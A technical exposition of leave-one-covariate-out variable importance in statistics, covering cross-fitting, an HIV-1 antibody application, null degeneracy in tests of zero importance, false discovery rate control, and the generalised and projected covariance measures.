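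The local interval contains Δ whenever the conformal interval contains the outcome. The conformal interval's 90% guarantee therefore applies to all covariates simultaneously, with no correction for their number. But the guarantee is an average over cases, and coverage may be lower at particular covariate values, so Lei and colleagues recommend reading the local pattern only loosely.

One example of the method uses 1,000 cases and six independent covariates, uniform between −1 and 1. The outcome is the sum of three curves, one for each of the first three covariates, plus noise. The first covariate matters only when it is negative, the second matters over its whole range, the third matters only when it is positive, and the other three never matter. The fitted model is a sum of splines (smooth curves), one for each covariate. Many intervals for the first three covariates are entirely above zero,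 in the regions where the corresponding curve is far from zero. All the intervals for the other three contain zero.

The reported noise variance of 1 does not fit these results. A 90% interval would then extend about 1.6 on each side of the prediction, so the two predictions would have to differ by more than 3.2 for an interval to lie above zero. None of the curves exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the intervals above zero must have come from data with much less noise.

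### Why the estimate of ψ needs no bias correction

An analyst can estimate ψ by the average difference in squared error on held-out cases. This is a plug-in estimate, in which fitted models replace the unknown conditional means in the formula. Plug-in estimates based on machine learning often inherit the bias of the fitted models, so statisticians usually add a correction term. Williamson and colleagues prove that LOCO does not need one for squared error and several other measures.

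For squared error, the proof takes a few lines. Let f be any fitted full model. Its error is the noise ε plus the distance μ(X,Z) − f(X,Z), and the cross term vanishes as it did for the two regressions. Therefore

E[(Y − f(X,Z))²] = E[ε²] + E[(μ(X,Z) − f(X,Z))²].

The expected squared error of a fitted reduced model g is, by the same argument, that of μ(Z) plus E[(μ(Z) − g(Z))²]. Subtracting the two equations gives

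procedure-specific LOCO = ψ + E[(μ(Z) − g(Z))²] − E[(μ(X,Z) − f(X,Z))²].

The estimation errors of the models enter only as squares because the conditional mean minimises the expected squared error. A small deviation from the conditional mean therefore hardly changes the expected squared error.

We could also estimate ψ by the average squared distance between the two models' predictions, but this plug-in estimate lacks this property. Suppose the reduced model is exact, and the full model captures 90% of the gap D between the two regressions at every point. The average squared distance is then 0.81ψ, 19% too low. The full model's estimation error of 0.1D adds 0.01ψ to its mean squared prediction error, so the difference in prediction errors is 0.99ψ, only 1% too low.

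Even a small bias matters if it is large relative to the width of the interval, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Williamson and colleagues therefore require the root mean square estimation error of each model to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, and its square is 0.01, the same as 1/√n. The error of a correctly specified linear regression shrinks much faster than required, in proportion to n^(−1/2). The requirement is weak enough that flexible methods, whose errors shrink more slowly, can also meet it.

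### Cross-fitting

A single split leaves the test cases out of the training and the training cases out of the evaluation. Cross-fitting uses every case for both purposes, but never evaluates a model on a case that helped to train it. With five folds, the steps are:

1. Divide the cases at random into five parts of about equal size.
2. Set aside the first part, and fit the full and reduced models to the other four.
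3. For each case in the first part, subtract the squared error of the full model from that of the reduced model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each of the other parts set aside, fitting both models afresh each time.
5. Average the differences over all the cases to estimate ψ.
6. Divide their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error, and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors for a 95% interval.

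*Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) gives the variance used in step 6, which is the variance of the difference between a case's two squared errors. The paper's formula for the estimate subtracts the errors in the wrong order, which reverses the estimate's sign but does not affect the variance. An analyst who divides the estimate by Var(Y) to express it as a fall in R² also has to allow for the error in estimating Var(Y).

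In the example with correlation 0.9, the difference for a case is D² + 2εD. Since D is normal and independent of ε, the variance of this difference is 2ψ² + 4ψ = 0.83. An estimate equal to the true value of 0.19 would have an interval from 0.13 to 0.25 with 1,000 cases, and from 0.01 to 0.37 with 100 cases. The variance falls to zero along with ψ, so this interval is valid only when ψ is above zero.

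Williamson and colleagues tested cross-fitting in simulations with between 100 and 4,000 cases, a yes-or-no outcome and two relevant covariates. They used four learning methods, including a random forest and the Super Learner, which combines several methods with weights chosen by cross-validation. Without cross-fitting, the 95% intervals from the random forest and the Super Learner contained the true value less than 95% of the time, even in large samples. With five-fold cross-fitting, coverage approached 95% for all four methods. In further simulations, adding many irrelevant covariates increased the bias and reduced the coverage in small samples, but both effects shrank as the samples grew.

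### The HIV-1 antibody study

Williamson and colleagues applied their method to VRC01, an antibody that blocks many variants of HIV-1. Two trials had tested whether VRC01 prevents infection, and they wanted to know which features of the virus might make it resistant to the antibody. The virus has thousands of amino-acid features, far too many for the trial analysis, so they used laboratory data to identify the most promising ones.

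The data covered 611 pseudoviruses, laboratory-made viruses carrying the outer protein of HIV-1 from infected people. The outcome was whether a low concentration of the antibody VRC01 neutralised half of the virus. The researchers sorted amino-acid features into 13 groups, such as the sites where the antibody binds, and measured each group's importance for classification accuracy and for AUC. They fitted the models with the Super Learner, using cross-fitting, and evaluated the full and reduced models on separate test cases so that the hypothesis tests would be valid when a group's importance was zero.

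The same five groups came out on top under both measures. Their p-values for AUC were:

| Group of features | p-value |
|---|---|
| Sites that bind CD4, the receptor on human cells | 6.98 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sites that bind VRC01 | 8.14 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sites with enough exposed surface | 1.69 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites | 4.66 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sites where sugars attach | 8.07 × 10⁻⁶ |

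All five remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 13 tests, which lowers the 5% threshold to 0.0038. The result for the CD4 binding sites agrees with earlier experiments, in which changes at these sites altered the virus's sensitivity to VRC01. The sizes of the importances and p-values depended heavily on the measure, but the ranking did not.

The reduced model in this study contained only the geographic region of the infected person, and the full model added one group of features. A group's importance therefore measures how much it improves prediction over geography alone, without accounting for the other 12 groups. This suits a first screening, but several groups may rank high because they contain the same information. For example, the sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites might add little to a model that already contained the binding sites.

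### What can go wrong

If the learning method is too weak for the data, the full model may miss the effect of X, which makes the estimate of ψ too low, or the reduced model may fail to use the information in Z, which makes it too high. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared six methods in 48 simulated settings, with 200 or 1,000 training cases and 10 or 50 covariates. They ranked the covariates by LOCO and, where k covariates affected the outcome, counted how many of those were in the top k. When the outcome depended only on products of covariates, the elastic net, a penalised linear regression, found 37% of the relevant covariates on average, while the other five methods found 79% to 83%. For linear outcomes, the elastic net was competitive with the other methods and gave the best predictions.

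Two of the other methods, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, are tabular foundation models, which use the training cases as context for their predictions without estimating new parameters for each data set. The remaining three are boosted trees. The tabular foundation models ranked the covariates by LOCO importance more accurately, most clearly for nonlinear outcomes and products. But with 1,000 cases, 50 covariates, a correlation of 0.9 and an outcome made only of products, they found 67% and 57% of the covariates with nonzero importance, compared with 75% for the boosted trees. The boosted trees also had only limited tuning. An analyst would do better to compare several methods on held-out data, separately for the full and the reduced regression, than to use one method for every data set.

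Tuning only the full model saves time, but the full model's settings may not suit the reduced model. The reduced model then predicts worse than it could, and X appears more important than it is. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reused the full model's settings in all their refits to save computation. They suspect that this made the boosted trees overfit when only one covariate remained, which can make a covariate appear to have negative predictive value on its own. In LOCO the reduced model usually keeps most of the covariates, so the mismatch should be milder unless the removed group is large. Lei and colleagues avoided the mismatch in the lasso example by repeating cross-validation for every refit.

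Default settings can cause the same problem. In the *xplainfi* example, the irrelevant covariate X₄ has a p-value of 2 × 10⁻³³ and an interval from 0.006 to 0.010. A likely cause is the number of covariates the random forest considers at each split. By default, this is the square root of the total, rounded down, which is 2 for four covariates but 1 for three. Removing any covariate therefore changes how the forest builds its trees. The forest may predict slightly worse without X₄, so the small p-value can be correct for procedure-specific LOCO even though ψ is zero. Setting the number by hand, or tuning it for both models, would remove this difference.

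Estimates can be negative for two reasons. If ψ is zero or small, chance will often make the average difference negative in a test sample. The full model may also really predict worse than the reduced model, for example because it overfits the extra covariates. If the whole interval for procedure-specific LOCO is below zero, the second explanation is more likely, and the analyst should improve the full model before drawing conclusions about ψ. Replacing negative estimates with zero before averaging over folds or repetitions would bias the average upwards.

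The test sample may be too small to estimate ψ precisely. In the example with correlation 0.9, reducing the standard error to a tenth of ψ takes about 2,300 test cases. With a single split, moving cases from training to testing narrows the interval but makes the models worse. It also changes the value of procedure-specific LOCO, because a model trained on 100 patients may use the blood test differently from one trained on 900. Tibshirani lists this sensitivity among the method's weaknesses.

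The result may also depend on the random split, because the interval of Lei and colleagues applies only to the two models fitted on one training half. An analyst may care more about the average importance over all training sets of that size, but Tibshirani warns that the interval need not be centred on this average, even in large samples. Repeating the split does not directly solve the problem, because each split has its own target and it is unclear how to combine the intervals. The target ψ, however, is the same for every split, so an analyst can repeat the cross-fitting with several random partitions and average the estimates to reduce the influence of any one partition.

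### Software

The R package *xplainfi* computes LOCO for single covariates and for groups, using any learning method in the mlr3 machine-learning framework. For a single split of the data, it offers the tests of Lei and colleagues and extends them to other measures of error. The resulting intervals treat the two fitted models as fixed. For learning methods that involve randomness, such as random forests, the developers recommend refitting the models several times to stabilise the estimate.

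The package also offers an interval based on many random splits, with a correction by Nadeau and Bengio. Dividing the variance of the results by the number of splits J would make the interval too narrow, because the splits share most of their cases. The correction instead multiplies the variance by 1/J plus the ratio of test cases to training cases. With 15 splits and two thirds of the cases in training, the standard error is almost three times as large as without the correction. The corrected interval assumes that the importance estimates are normally distributed. Its use with LOCO is experimental, and researchers have evaluated it mainly for permutation importance, where its coverage is imperfect but better than that of the uncorrected interval.

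The R package *vimp* (Williamson, 2025) estimates ψ, either by fitting the models with the Super Learner or by using predictions the analyst has already made. Its intervals rely on both regressions being accurate enough for the theory above. By default, the package evaluates the full and reduced models on separate cases. According to the change log in CRAN's *vimp 2.3.6*, turning this off makes the inference invalid for covariates with zero importance. Users can also choose a point estimate from the whole data set, but the interval still comes from the split data, so the two may not match in small samples.

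### Survival times and treatment effects

In *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating Time to Event Predictions*, Cwiling, Perduca and Bouaziz (2023) extend the approach of Lei and colleagues to survival times, where some patients leave a study before the event occurs. They predict the time to the event up to a fixed horizon, and give extra weight to patients with complete records to make up for those who left early. Their overall test of a covariate's importance is a modified sign test, which assumes that leaving the study is unrelated to both the event time and the covariates. In *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) replace the conditional mean of the outcome with the average treatment effect among people who share the same covariate values. A covariate then has zero LOCO importance if the average effect does not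 vary with it once the other covariates are known, even if it predicts the outcome well.

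## Testing whether the importance is zero

The interval for ψ described above fails at ψ = 0, which is the null hypothesis in a test of conditional mean independence. The leading variance of the estimator approaches zero as ψ does, and the usual normal approximation no longer holds. This problem is called null degeneracy.

### The square of a normal mean

Verdinelli and Wasserman illustrate the problem with a simpler quantity. Suppose n independent observations come from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1, and the aim is to estimate θ². The natural estimate is the square of the sample average. The average equals θ + N/√n, where N is a standard normal variable, so the estimate is

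(θ + N/√n)² = θ² + 2θN/√n + N²/n.

When n = 100 and θ = 1, the middle term has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the last term averages only 0.01, so the estimate is close to normal. If θ = 0, only the last term remains, so the estimate is N²/100, a scaled chi-squared variable that is never negative and has a standard deviation of 0.014. If θ = 0.1, the middle and last terms are of similar size, and the distribution is neither normal nor chi-squared. A larger sample moves this intermediate zone closer to zero, to values of θ around 1/√n, but does not remove it.

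The usual standard error for this estimate is 2/√n times the absolute value of the sample average. When θ = 0, the estimate divided by this standard error is |N|/2. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when this ratio exceeds 1.645, or equivalently when |N| exceeds 3.29, so it rejects 0.1% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### Why the ordinary t-test fails

LOCO has the same problem because ψ is also an average of squares. The difference between the two squared errors for one case is D² + 2εD, where D is again the gap between the two regressions. If the regressions are equal, this difference is zero for every case, so a t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, would divide zero by zero.

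Fitted models are never exactly equal to the conditional means, so in practice the t-test does return a number. But under the null hypothesis, that number reflects only the models' estimation errors. Let u be the estimation error of the full model for a given case, and v that of the reduced model. The difference in squared errors is then

v² − u² + 2ε(u − v).

Suppose the noise has variance 1, and u and v are independent normal variables with mean zero and variances 0.01 and 0.02. The difference has mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.35. With 1,000 test cases the standard error is 0.011, so the average difference is centred 0.9 standard errors above zero, and a one-sided 5% test rejects 23% of the time. With 10,000 test cases it rejects 89% of the time. If the full model has the larger error instead, which is plausible because it has more covariates to fit, the test with 1,000 cases rejects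 only 0.5% of the time.

Better models do not necessarily solve this. If both mean squares fall to a quarter, the mean difference also falls to a quarter, but the standard deviation only halves. If the test sample is also four times as large, the ratio of the mean to the standard error does not change. With flexible methods, whose errors shrink more slowly than this, the ratio grows. In a simulation by Dai and colleagues with neural networks and a true null hypothesis, the rejection rate of an uncorrected 5% test rose from 8.3% with 2,000 cases to 10.9% with 6,000 and 19.3% with 10,000.

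These rejections are correct for procedure-specific LOCO, because the reduced model in the example predicts worse than the full model, but they are not evidence that ψ is positive.

### Evaluating the two errors on separate halves

Williamson and colleagues avoid the degeneracy by estimating the two errors from different cases. The squared errors of each regression vary from case to case even when ψ = 0. They cancel only because the paired difference uses the same cases for both. With six folds, the test works as follows:

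1. Assign three of the folds to the full regression and the other three to the reduced regression.
2. For each fold, fit the assigned regression to the other five folds and compute its squared errors on the fold left out.
3. Average the squared errors of the full regression over its three folds, and those of the reduced regression over its three.
4. Subtract the full average from the reduced average, and divide by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁² and s₂² are the variances of the two sets of squared errors and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases.
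5. Reject ψ = 0 at the 5% level if the result exceeds 1.645.

The test is one-sided because ψ cannot be negative. The fitted regressions must be as accurate for the test as for the interval for ψ. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the estimate gives a 95% lower confidence bound, which remains valid when ψ = 0. A two-sided interval is also valid, but checking whether it contains zero is a less powerful test.

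The cost is a large loss of precision. Take the running example with correlation 0.9, where ψ = 0.19, and suppose that both conditional means are known. The errors of the full and reduced regressions are normal with variances 1 and 1.19. The square of a normal error with variance s has variance 2s², so the squared errors have variances 2 and 2(1.19)² = 2.83. With n/2 cases for each, the estimate of ψ has variance

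(2 + 2.83)/(n/2) = 9.66/n.

For 80% power at the one-sided 5% level, ψ has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors above zero. Therefore

n = 9.66 × 2.487² / 0.19² ≈ 1,660.

The paired difference has variance 2ψ² + 4ψ = 0.83, and the same calculation gives 0.83 × 2.487² / 0.19² ≈ 143 cases. Using separate halves requires more than eleven times as many, but the paired test is invalid when the importance is zero.

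The gap widens as ψ gets smaller. The next table shows this for smaller coefficients on X, which reduce ψ by factors of 10 and then 100.

| ψ | Cases needed, separate halves | Cases needed, paired difference (invalid at zero) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1,660 | 143 |
| 0.019 | 140,000 | 1,310 |
| 0.0019 | 13,700,000 | 13,000 |

For small ψ, the standard error with separate halves is about √(8/n) and doesn't shrink with ψ, so the power depends on √n times ψ. If √n times ψ tends to zero as the sample grows, the power falls to 5%, no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time. The standard error of the paired difference is about 2√(ψ/n), which shrinks with ψ. The ratio of effect to standard error is then √(nψ)/2, so this test can detect effects of order 1/n. Lundborg and colleagues point out that the best tests in a linear model also detect effects of order 1/n, so using separate halves loses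 a lot of power even in the simplest setting.

### When separate halves still fail

Williamson and colleagues measure predictive performance by R² in their first example, and they require the full set of covariates to have some predictive value. Without this requirement, the test can fail in another way. If no covariate predicts Y, both regressions are constant and have an R² of zero. The estimate of R² then has the same degeneracy as the estimate of θ² above, and separating the halves does not remove it.

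For normal data, the variance of an estimated R² is approximately 4R²(1 − R²)²/n, which is zero at R² = 0. Lundborg and colleagues analyze a linear model with two irrelevant covariates, fitted by least squares and evaluated on the same cases. In large samples, the test statistic is positive 71% of the time rather than 50%, because the full model has one more coefficient to fit the noise. The test may reject too often or too rarely, depending on the significance level and on how the analyst estimates the variance. Lundborg and colleagues expect the same problem with flexible methods and cross-fitting.

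Comparing the squared errors directly, without dividing by Var(Y), avoids this failure because Y's squared distance from its mean still varies from case to case even if nothing predicts Y. The direct comparison also has more power in the running example, where R² is 0.792 for the full regression and 0.752 for the reduced one. The two variance terms are 0.137 and 0.185, so the estimated fall in R² has variance 2(0.137 + 0.185)/n. Detecting a fall of 0.04 with 80% power then takes about 2,540 cases, compared with 1,660 for the direct comparison. The R² comparison needs more cases because each half uses its own estimate of Var(Y).

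### Adding noise

Dai and colleagues keep the paired difference and add artificial noise to it. For each of m test cases, they calculate

Δᵢ + ρNᵢ,

where Δᵢ is the reduced model's error minus the full model's, Nᵢ is a fresh standard normal draw and ρ sets the amount of noise. They then apply an ordinary one-sided t-test. Under the null hypothesis, the variance of these values approaches ρ² instead of zero, so the normal approximation works again.

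The noise makes the bias from the fitted models smaller relative to the standard error but does not remove it. In the earlier example with mean squares of 0.01 and 0.02, setting ρ = 1 reduces the rejection rate from 23% to 9% with 1,000 test cases, and from 89% to 24% with 10,000. The number of test cases, m, therefore has to stay small relative to the accuracy of the models. If the bias shrinks like n^(−γ) with n training cases, m must be small compared with n^(2γ).

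They give two ways to meet this condition. The first is to let the test sample grow only with the logarithm of the training sample, which would set aside 1,312 of 10,000 cases for testing but only 1,664 of 100,000. This controls the type I error but, as they acknowledge, wastes power. The second is to shuffle the values of X, try several values of ρ and several splits on the shuffled data, and choose the smallest values that keep the rejection rate at 5%. This usually takes two or three rounds of training, or about ten when the analyst combines five random splits.

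Shuffling breaks the link between X and Z as well as between X and Y, so the shuffled data may not resemble the real data under the null hypothesis. Dai and colleagues criticise permutation tests for this reason, but the same objection applies to their own tuning of ρ, which they describe as heuristic. If X and Z are strongly correlated, a value of ρ that works on the shuffled data may be too small for the real data.

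In the neural network simulation where the uncorrected test rejected up to 19.3% of the time, adding noise with ρ = 1 kept the rejection rate between 5.3% and 6.1%. With 6,000 cases and 100 covariates, the test with noise detected the hardest of three relevant groups 61% of the time, compared with 18% for a version that evaluates the two models on separate halves of the test sample.

Combining the p-values from five random splits increased the 61% to 86%. One way to combine them is to multiply the q-th smallest of U p-values by U/q, with q chosen in advance. With five splits, for example, the analyst could multiply the third smallest p-value by 5/3.

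Combining does not make up for a model that is too simple. When the fitted network had half the width of the network that generated the data, the combined test rejected a true null hypothesis 14% of the time, compared with 3% when the width was correct.

### Widening the standard error

Verdinelli and Wasserman argue that the artificial noise is unnecessary, because the analyst can widen the interval directly. They replace the standard error se of the paired estimate with

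√(se² + c²/n),

where c is a constant. When ψ is near zero, se is much smaller than c/√n, so the interval is far wider than the actual spread of the estimate. Chebyshev's inequality then shows that the interval contains ψ with probability approaching one, provided that the bias of the estimate shrinks faster than 1/√n and its variance faster than 1/n. A 5% test based on the interval therefore rejects a true null hypothesis much less than 5% of the time.

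The method needs no extra fits, splits or random numbers. It is also more powerful than adding the same amount of noise. In the running example, with known conditional means, adding noise with ρ = 1 requires 314 test cases for 80% power, while widening with c = 1 requires 249. Both tests have the same standard error, but the noise also makes the estimate more variable.

The 2021 preprint of *Decorrelated Variable Importance* sets c = (Var[Y])² "to put the quantity on the right scale". But ψ and its standard error are in squared units of Y, so c should be too, whereas (Var[Y])² is in fourth-power units. The intended definition may have been c² = (Var[Y])², which would make c equal to Var(Y) and give it the right units.

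The units affect the result. If the clinic recorded blood pressure in centimetres of mercury instead of millimetres, ψ and Var(Y) would both be divided by 100, but (Var[Y])² would be divided by 10,000. The same data could lead to a rejection in centimetres but not in millimetres. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman instead extend each end of the interval by the standard deviation of Y divided by √n. This amount scales differently from both ψ and (Var[Y])², so for ψ the result still depends on the units. Setting c = Var(Y) removes this dependence.

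| Test in the running example, conditional means known | Cases for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Paired difference, invalid at ψ = 0 | 143 |
| Widened, c = 1 | 249 |
| Added noise, ρ = 1 | 314 |
| Extended by the standard deviation of Y over √n | 551 |
| Separate halves, squared error | 1,660 |
| Widened, c = Var(Y) = 4.8 | 2,150 |
| Separate halves, R² | 2,540 |
| Widened, c = (Var[Y])² = 23.04 | 41,500 |

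The power of the test is sensitive to c, although *Feature Importance* describes the method as "quite insensitive to the choice of c", which may be true of the coverage of the intervals. The small sample sizes near the top of the table are not a reason to prefer those tests. Any positive ρ or c would be enough if the conditional means were known, but in practice ρ and c have to be large enough to outweigh the unknown errors of the fitted models.

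Verdinelli and Wasserman regard all three repairs as versions of the same idea, since each adds uncertainty of order 1/√n and so loses efficiency when ψ is near zero. Ideally, an interval would have length of order 1/√n when ψ is well above zero and 1/n when ψ is zero, with correct coverage for every value of ψ. In 2023 they knew of no such interval.

### A smallest importance that matters

To avoid rejecting when the importance is too small to be useful, Williamson and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold τ, the smallest importance that would matter, and testing whether ψ is at most τ. The analyst subtracts τ from the estimate, divides by the standard error, and rejects if the result exceeds 1.645. The clinic could set τ at the smallest reduction in squared error that would justify the price of the blood test, so that a rejection would support buying it.

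Showing that ψ exceeds a positive threshold τ takes more data than showing that it exceeds zero. If τ = 0.05 in the running example, the distance to detect is 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.14. With separate halves, the required sample is 9.66 × 2.487² / 0.14², or about 3,050 cases.

Williamson and colleagues recommend separate halves here too, because the range from 0 to τ includes ψ = 0. This precaution seems unnecessary when τ is well above zero. The test can reject only if the estimate is greater than τ. If ψ = 0, the paired estimate approaches zero as the sample grows, so a rejection becomes very unlikely, whatever the shape of the estimate's distribution. If ψ = τ, the paired estimate is not degenerate, and the normal approximation holds. The paired test would need only about 263 cases in the example. The argument does require τ to be large compared with the mean squared errors of the fitted regressions,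 so the original problem returns if, for example, τ is 0.01 and these errors are also about 0.01.

### Testing many covariates

If an analyst tests 20 irrelevant covariates at the 5% level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests and keeps this chance at or below 5%, even if the tests are dependent. In the running example, correcting for 13 groups raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.67 and the required sample size for separate halves from 1,660 to about 3,290.

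With hundreds of covariates, analysts often accept a few false discoveries in return for more true ones. They control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, where the share counts as zero when nothing is rejected. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts k p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest j for which the j-th p-value is at most j/k times the target rate, and rejects the hypotheses with the j smallest p-values. With five covariates and a target of 20%, the limits are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20. If the p-values were 0.01, 0.03, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the procedure would reject the first three hypotheses.

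Wen, Ren and Zou (2026), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures*, explain why this procedure works badly with LOCO p-values from separate halves. For an irrelevant covariate, the reduced regression equals the full one, and both leave only the noise ε. The estimated importance is then roughly the average of ε² in one half minus its average in the other. This difference is the same for every irrelevant covariate, so when it happens to be large, they all look important together. In their simulations, the procedure tended to select either nothing or almost everything. Its false discovery rate was below the target, but that rate is an average over data sets and gives little assurance about any single one.

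To fix this, they randomly re-split the evaluation cases into halves for each covariate. This requires no new model fits, and it makes the estimates for irrelevant covariates almost uncorrelated. Those estimates are also roughly symmetric around zero, so the number of covariates with estimates below −t approximates the number of irrelevant ones above t. If 3 covariates are below −t and 20 are above t, the estimated false discovery rate at t is 3/20, or 15%. The analyst uses the smallest t at which this estimated rate is no higher than the target.

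Wen and colleagues also replace LOCO with MAS, which sets a covariate to a constant in the fitted full model and measures how much the error rises, so it needs no reduced models. They recommend the constant 1.645 for standardised covariates. They compared the methods on linear data with 400 cases, using the lasso, with one covariate in ten relevant and a target rate of 20%. The comparison included the knockoffs method, which adds artificial copies of the covariates and checks whether the originals do better.

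| Method | Power, 50 covariates | Power, 150 covariates | Power, 250 covariates | False discovery rate, 250 covariates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO with Benjamini–Hochberg | 46.7% | 15.0% | 16.2% | 14.6% |
| LOCO with new halves for each covariate | 37.9% | 4.4% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| MAS | 100.0% | 97.7% | 65.5% | 19.3% |
| Knockoffs | 95.2% | 91.6% | 55.1% | 4.4% |

The sample-size formula predicts LOCO's low power. With 250 covariates, each relevant one had a ψ of about 0.075, and a single 5% test with separate halves would need about 9,400 cases to detect it with 80% power. The MAS importance of each relevant covariate was about 0.59, because MAS importance does not fall when covariates are correlated. With 250 covariates, MAS was also more than a hundred times faster than LOCO.

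MAS does not estimate ψ. It relies on the fitted model's predictions at covariate values that may be rare or absent in the data, and the most favourable case for this is a linear model fitted to linear data. A larger constant increases power but also the risk of false discoveries. With 300 covariates, 400 cases and one covariate in five relevant, raising the constant from 1.645 to 2.33 increased the power from 8.5% to 30.6% and the false discovery rate from 14.2% to 22.5%, which is above the target.

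On more complex nonlinear data, MAS with an ensemble of learning methods had about the same power as knockoffs. Its false discovery rate stayed close to 20% or below, while the rate for knockoffs reached 29.5% when the covariates were heavy-tailed and strongly correlated. These results favour MAS or knockoffs over LOCO for selecting from hundreds of covariates. LOCO is better suited to testing a few groups of covariates chosen in advance, where a Bonferroni correction reduces power only slightly.

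### When the test does not reject

Failing to reject ψ = 0 does not show that X is unimportant. With 500 cases, the test with separate halves detects the importance of 0.19 in the running example only 39% of the time. The estimate has a standard error of 0.14, so a value of 0.10 would not be significant, but its 95% upper confidence bound would be 0.33, well above the true value.

To show that X adds little, the analyst has to reverse the threshold test and reject the hypothesis that ψ is at least τ, which happens when the upper confidence bound is below τ. Suppose that ψ is zero, the noise has variance 1 and τ = 0.05. The estimate from separate halves then has variance 8/n, and 80% power requires 8 × 2.487² / 0.05², or about 19,800 cases. The paired estimate would need far fewer, again provided that τ is large compared with the errors of the regressions.

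A covariate may also have no importance of its own because the remaining covariates contain the same information. Dai and colleagues used 11,709 images to test which parts of a face a neural network needs to recognise expressions. Removing the region around the left eye gave a p-value of 0.16, removing the region around the right eye gave 0.36, and removing both gave 0.006. An analyst who tested only one eye at a time might have concluded that the eyes do not matter.

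## Tests built on residuals instead of error differences

An analyst can also test ψ = 0 without comparing two prediction errors, by checking whether X helps to predict what the reduced regression leaves over. Lundborg and colleagues start from the fact that conditional mean independence holds exactly when the residual Y − μ(Z) is uncorrelated with every function of X and Z that has a finite mean square:

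E[(Y − μ(Z)) f(X,Z)] = 0 for every such f.

To see why, we can write the residual as ε + D, where D is again the gap between the two regressions. The ε term averages to zero, as in the derivation of ψ, so the left side equals E[D f(X,Z)]. This is zero for every f if D is zero. Otherwise, we can choose f = D, which makes the left side E[D²] = ψ > 0.

When ψ = 0, the residual is the noise ε, so its product with a fixed f still varies from case to case. The usual normal approximation therefore applies to the average of this product, without artificial noise or separate halves. The difficulty is now choosing f, because the test can miss a large effect if f is chosen poorly.

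### The generalised covariance measure

The generalised covariance measure (GCM), the residual-based test of Shah and Peters, uses the part of X that Z cannot predict, f = X − E[X | Z]. For a single covariate X, it has four steps:

1. Regress Y on Z and keep the residuals.
2. Regress X on Z and keep the residuals.
3. Multiply the two residuals of each case to get R₁, …, Rₙ.
4. Compute T = √n R̄ / s, where R̄ is the average of the products and s is their standard deviation. Reject at the 5% level if T is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

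The second regression protects the test against errors in the first. Suppose ψ = 0 and the fitted regressions of Y and X miss their conditional means by a and b. Each product is (ε + a)(ξ + b), where ξ is the true residual of X. If the fits come from other data, the terms with ε or ξ average to zero, so the product has mean E[ab]. In absolute value, this mean is at most the square root of the product of the two mean squared errors, and it is close to zero if the errors are unrelated.

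In the earlier example of a failing t-test, the reduced model had a mean squared error of 0.02, and the paired LOCO test rejected a true null hypothesis 23% of the time with 1,000 test cases. If the regression of X also has a mean squared error of 0.02, and both residuals have variance 1, the GCM rejects at most about 10% of the time. It reaches that rate only if the errors of the two regressions are exactly proportional, and it rejects about 5% of the time if they are independent.

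The GCM has a blind spot. Let X, Z and ε be independent standard normal variables, and let Y = X² + ε. Z is irrelevant, so the residual of Y is X² − 1 + ε and the residual of X is X itself. The mean of their product is

E[X(X² − 1 + ε)] = E[X³] − E[X] + E[Xε] = 0.

The GCM therefore rejects only about 5% of the time, even in large samples, although ψ = 2 and X explains two thirds of the variance of Y. High and low values of X both raise Y, and their contributions to the covariance cancel.

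Interactions can cause the same problem. If Y = XZ + ε with independent normal X and Z, the covariance of X and Y given Z has the same sign as Z and averages to zero. A weighted version of the GCM multiplies the residual products by a function of Z, so it can detect this effect. It can't detect an effect of X², because the covariance is then zero at every value of Z. Shah and Peters suggested running the test on several transformations of X and Z and using the largest statistic. But as Lundborg and colleagues point out, it is unclear which transformations to choose, and each one adds a regression.

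### Learning the function from the data

The projected covariance measure (PCM) of Lundborg and colleagues uses half of the data to learn a suitable f and the other half to test it. The best f makes the mean of the residual product as large as possible relative to its standard deviation. They show that this function is

f(X,Z) = (μ(X,Z) − μ(Z)) / Var(Y | X,Z),

which is the gap D divided by the noise variance. If the noise variance is the same for everybody, the division makes no difference to the test. If one group of patients has noise with three times the standard deviation, the division gives D one ninth of the weight in that group.

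The algorithm is as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a learning half and a testing half.
2. In the learning half, regress Y on X and Z. If the fitted model has terms that involve only Z, delete them.
3. Regress the resulting predictions on Z, still in the learning half, and subtract the fit. What remains is an estimate of D.
4. Check that this estimate has a positive covariance with the residual of Y in the learning half. If the covariance is negative, reverse the sign of the estimate.
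5. Regress the squared residuals from step 2 on X and Z to estimate the noise variance. Divide the estimate of D by it to get f̂.
6. In the testing half, regress f̂(X,Z) on Z and keep the residuals.
7. In the testing half, regress Y on Z and keep the residuals.
8. Multiply the two residuals of each case, and divide the average product by its standard error to get T.
9. Reject ψ = 0 at the 5% level if T is greater than 1.645.

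The last four steps are the GCM with f̂ in place of X. The test is one-sided because the learning half determines the sign of f̂. X can also be a group of covariates or something more complicated, such as an image, because f̂ reduces it to a single number.

Step 6 makes the bias depend on the product of two errors, as in the GCM. Without it, any error in the regression of Y on Z could bias the test by itself, because the fit in step 3 removes the dependence on Z only approximately.

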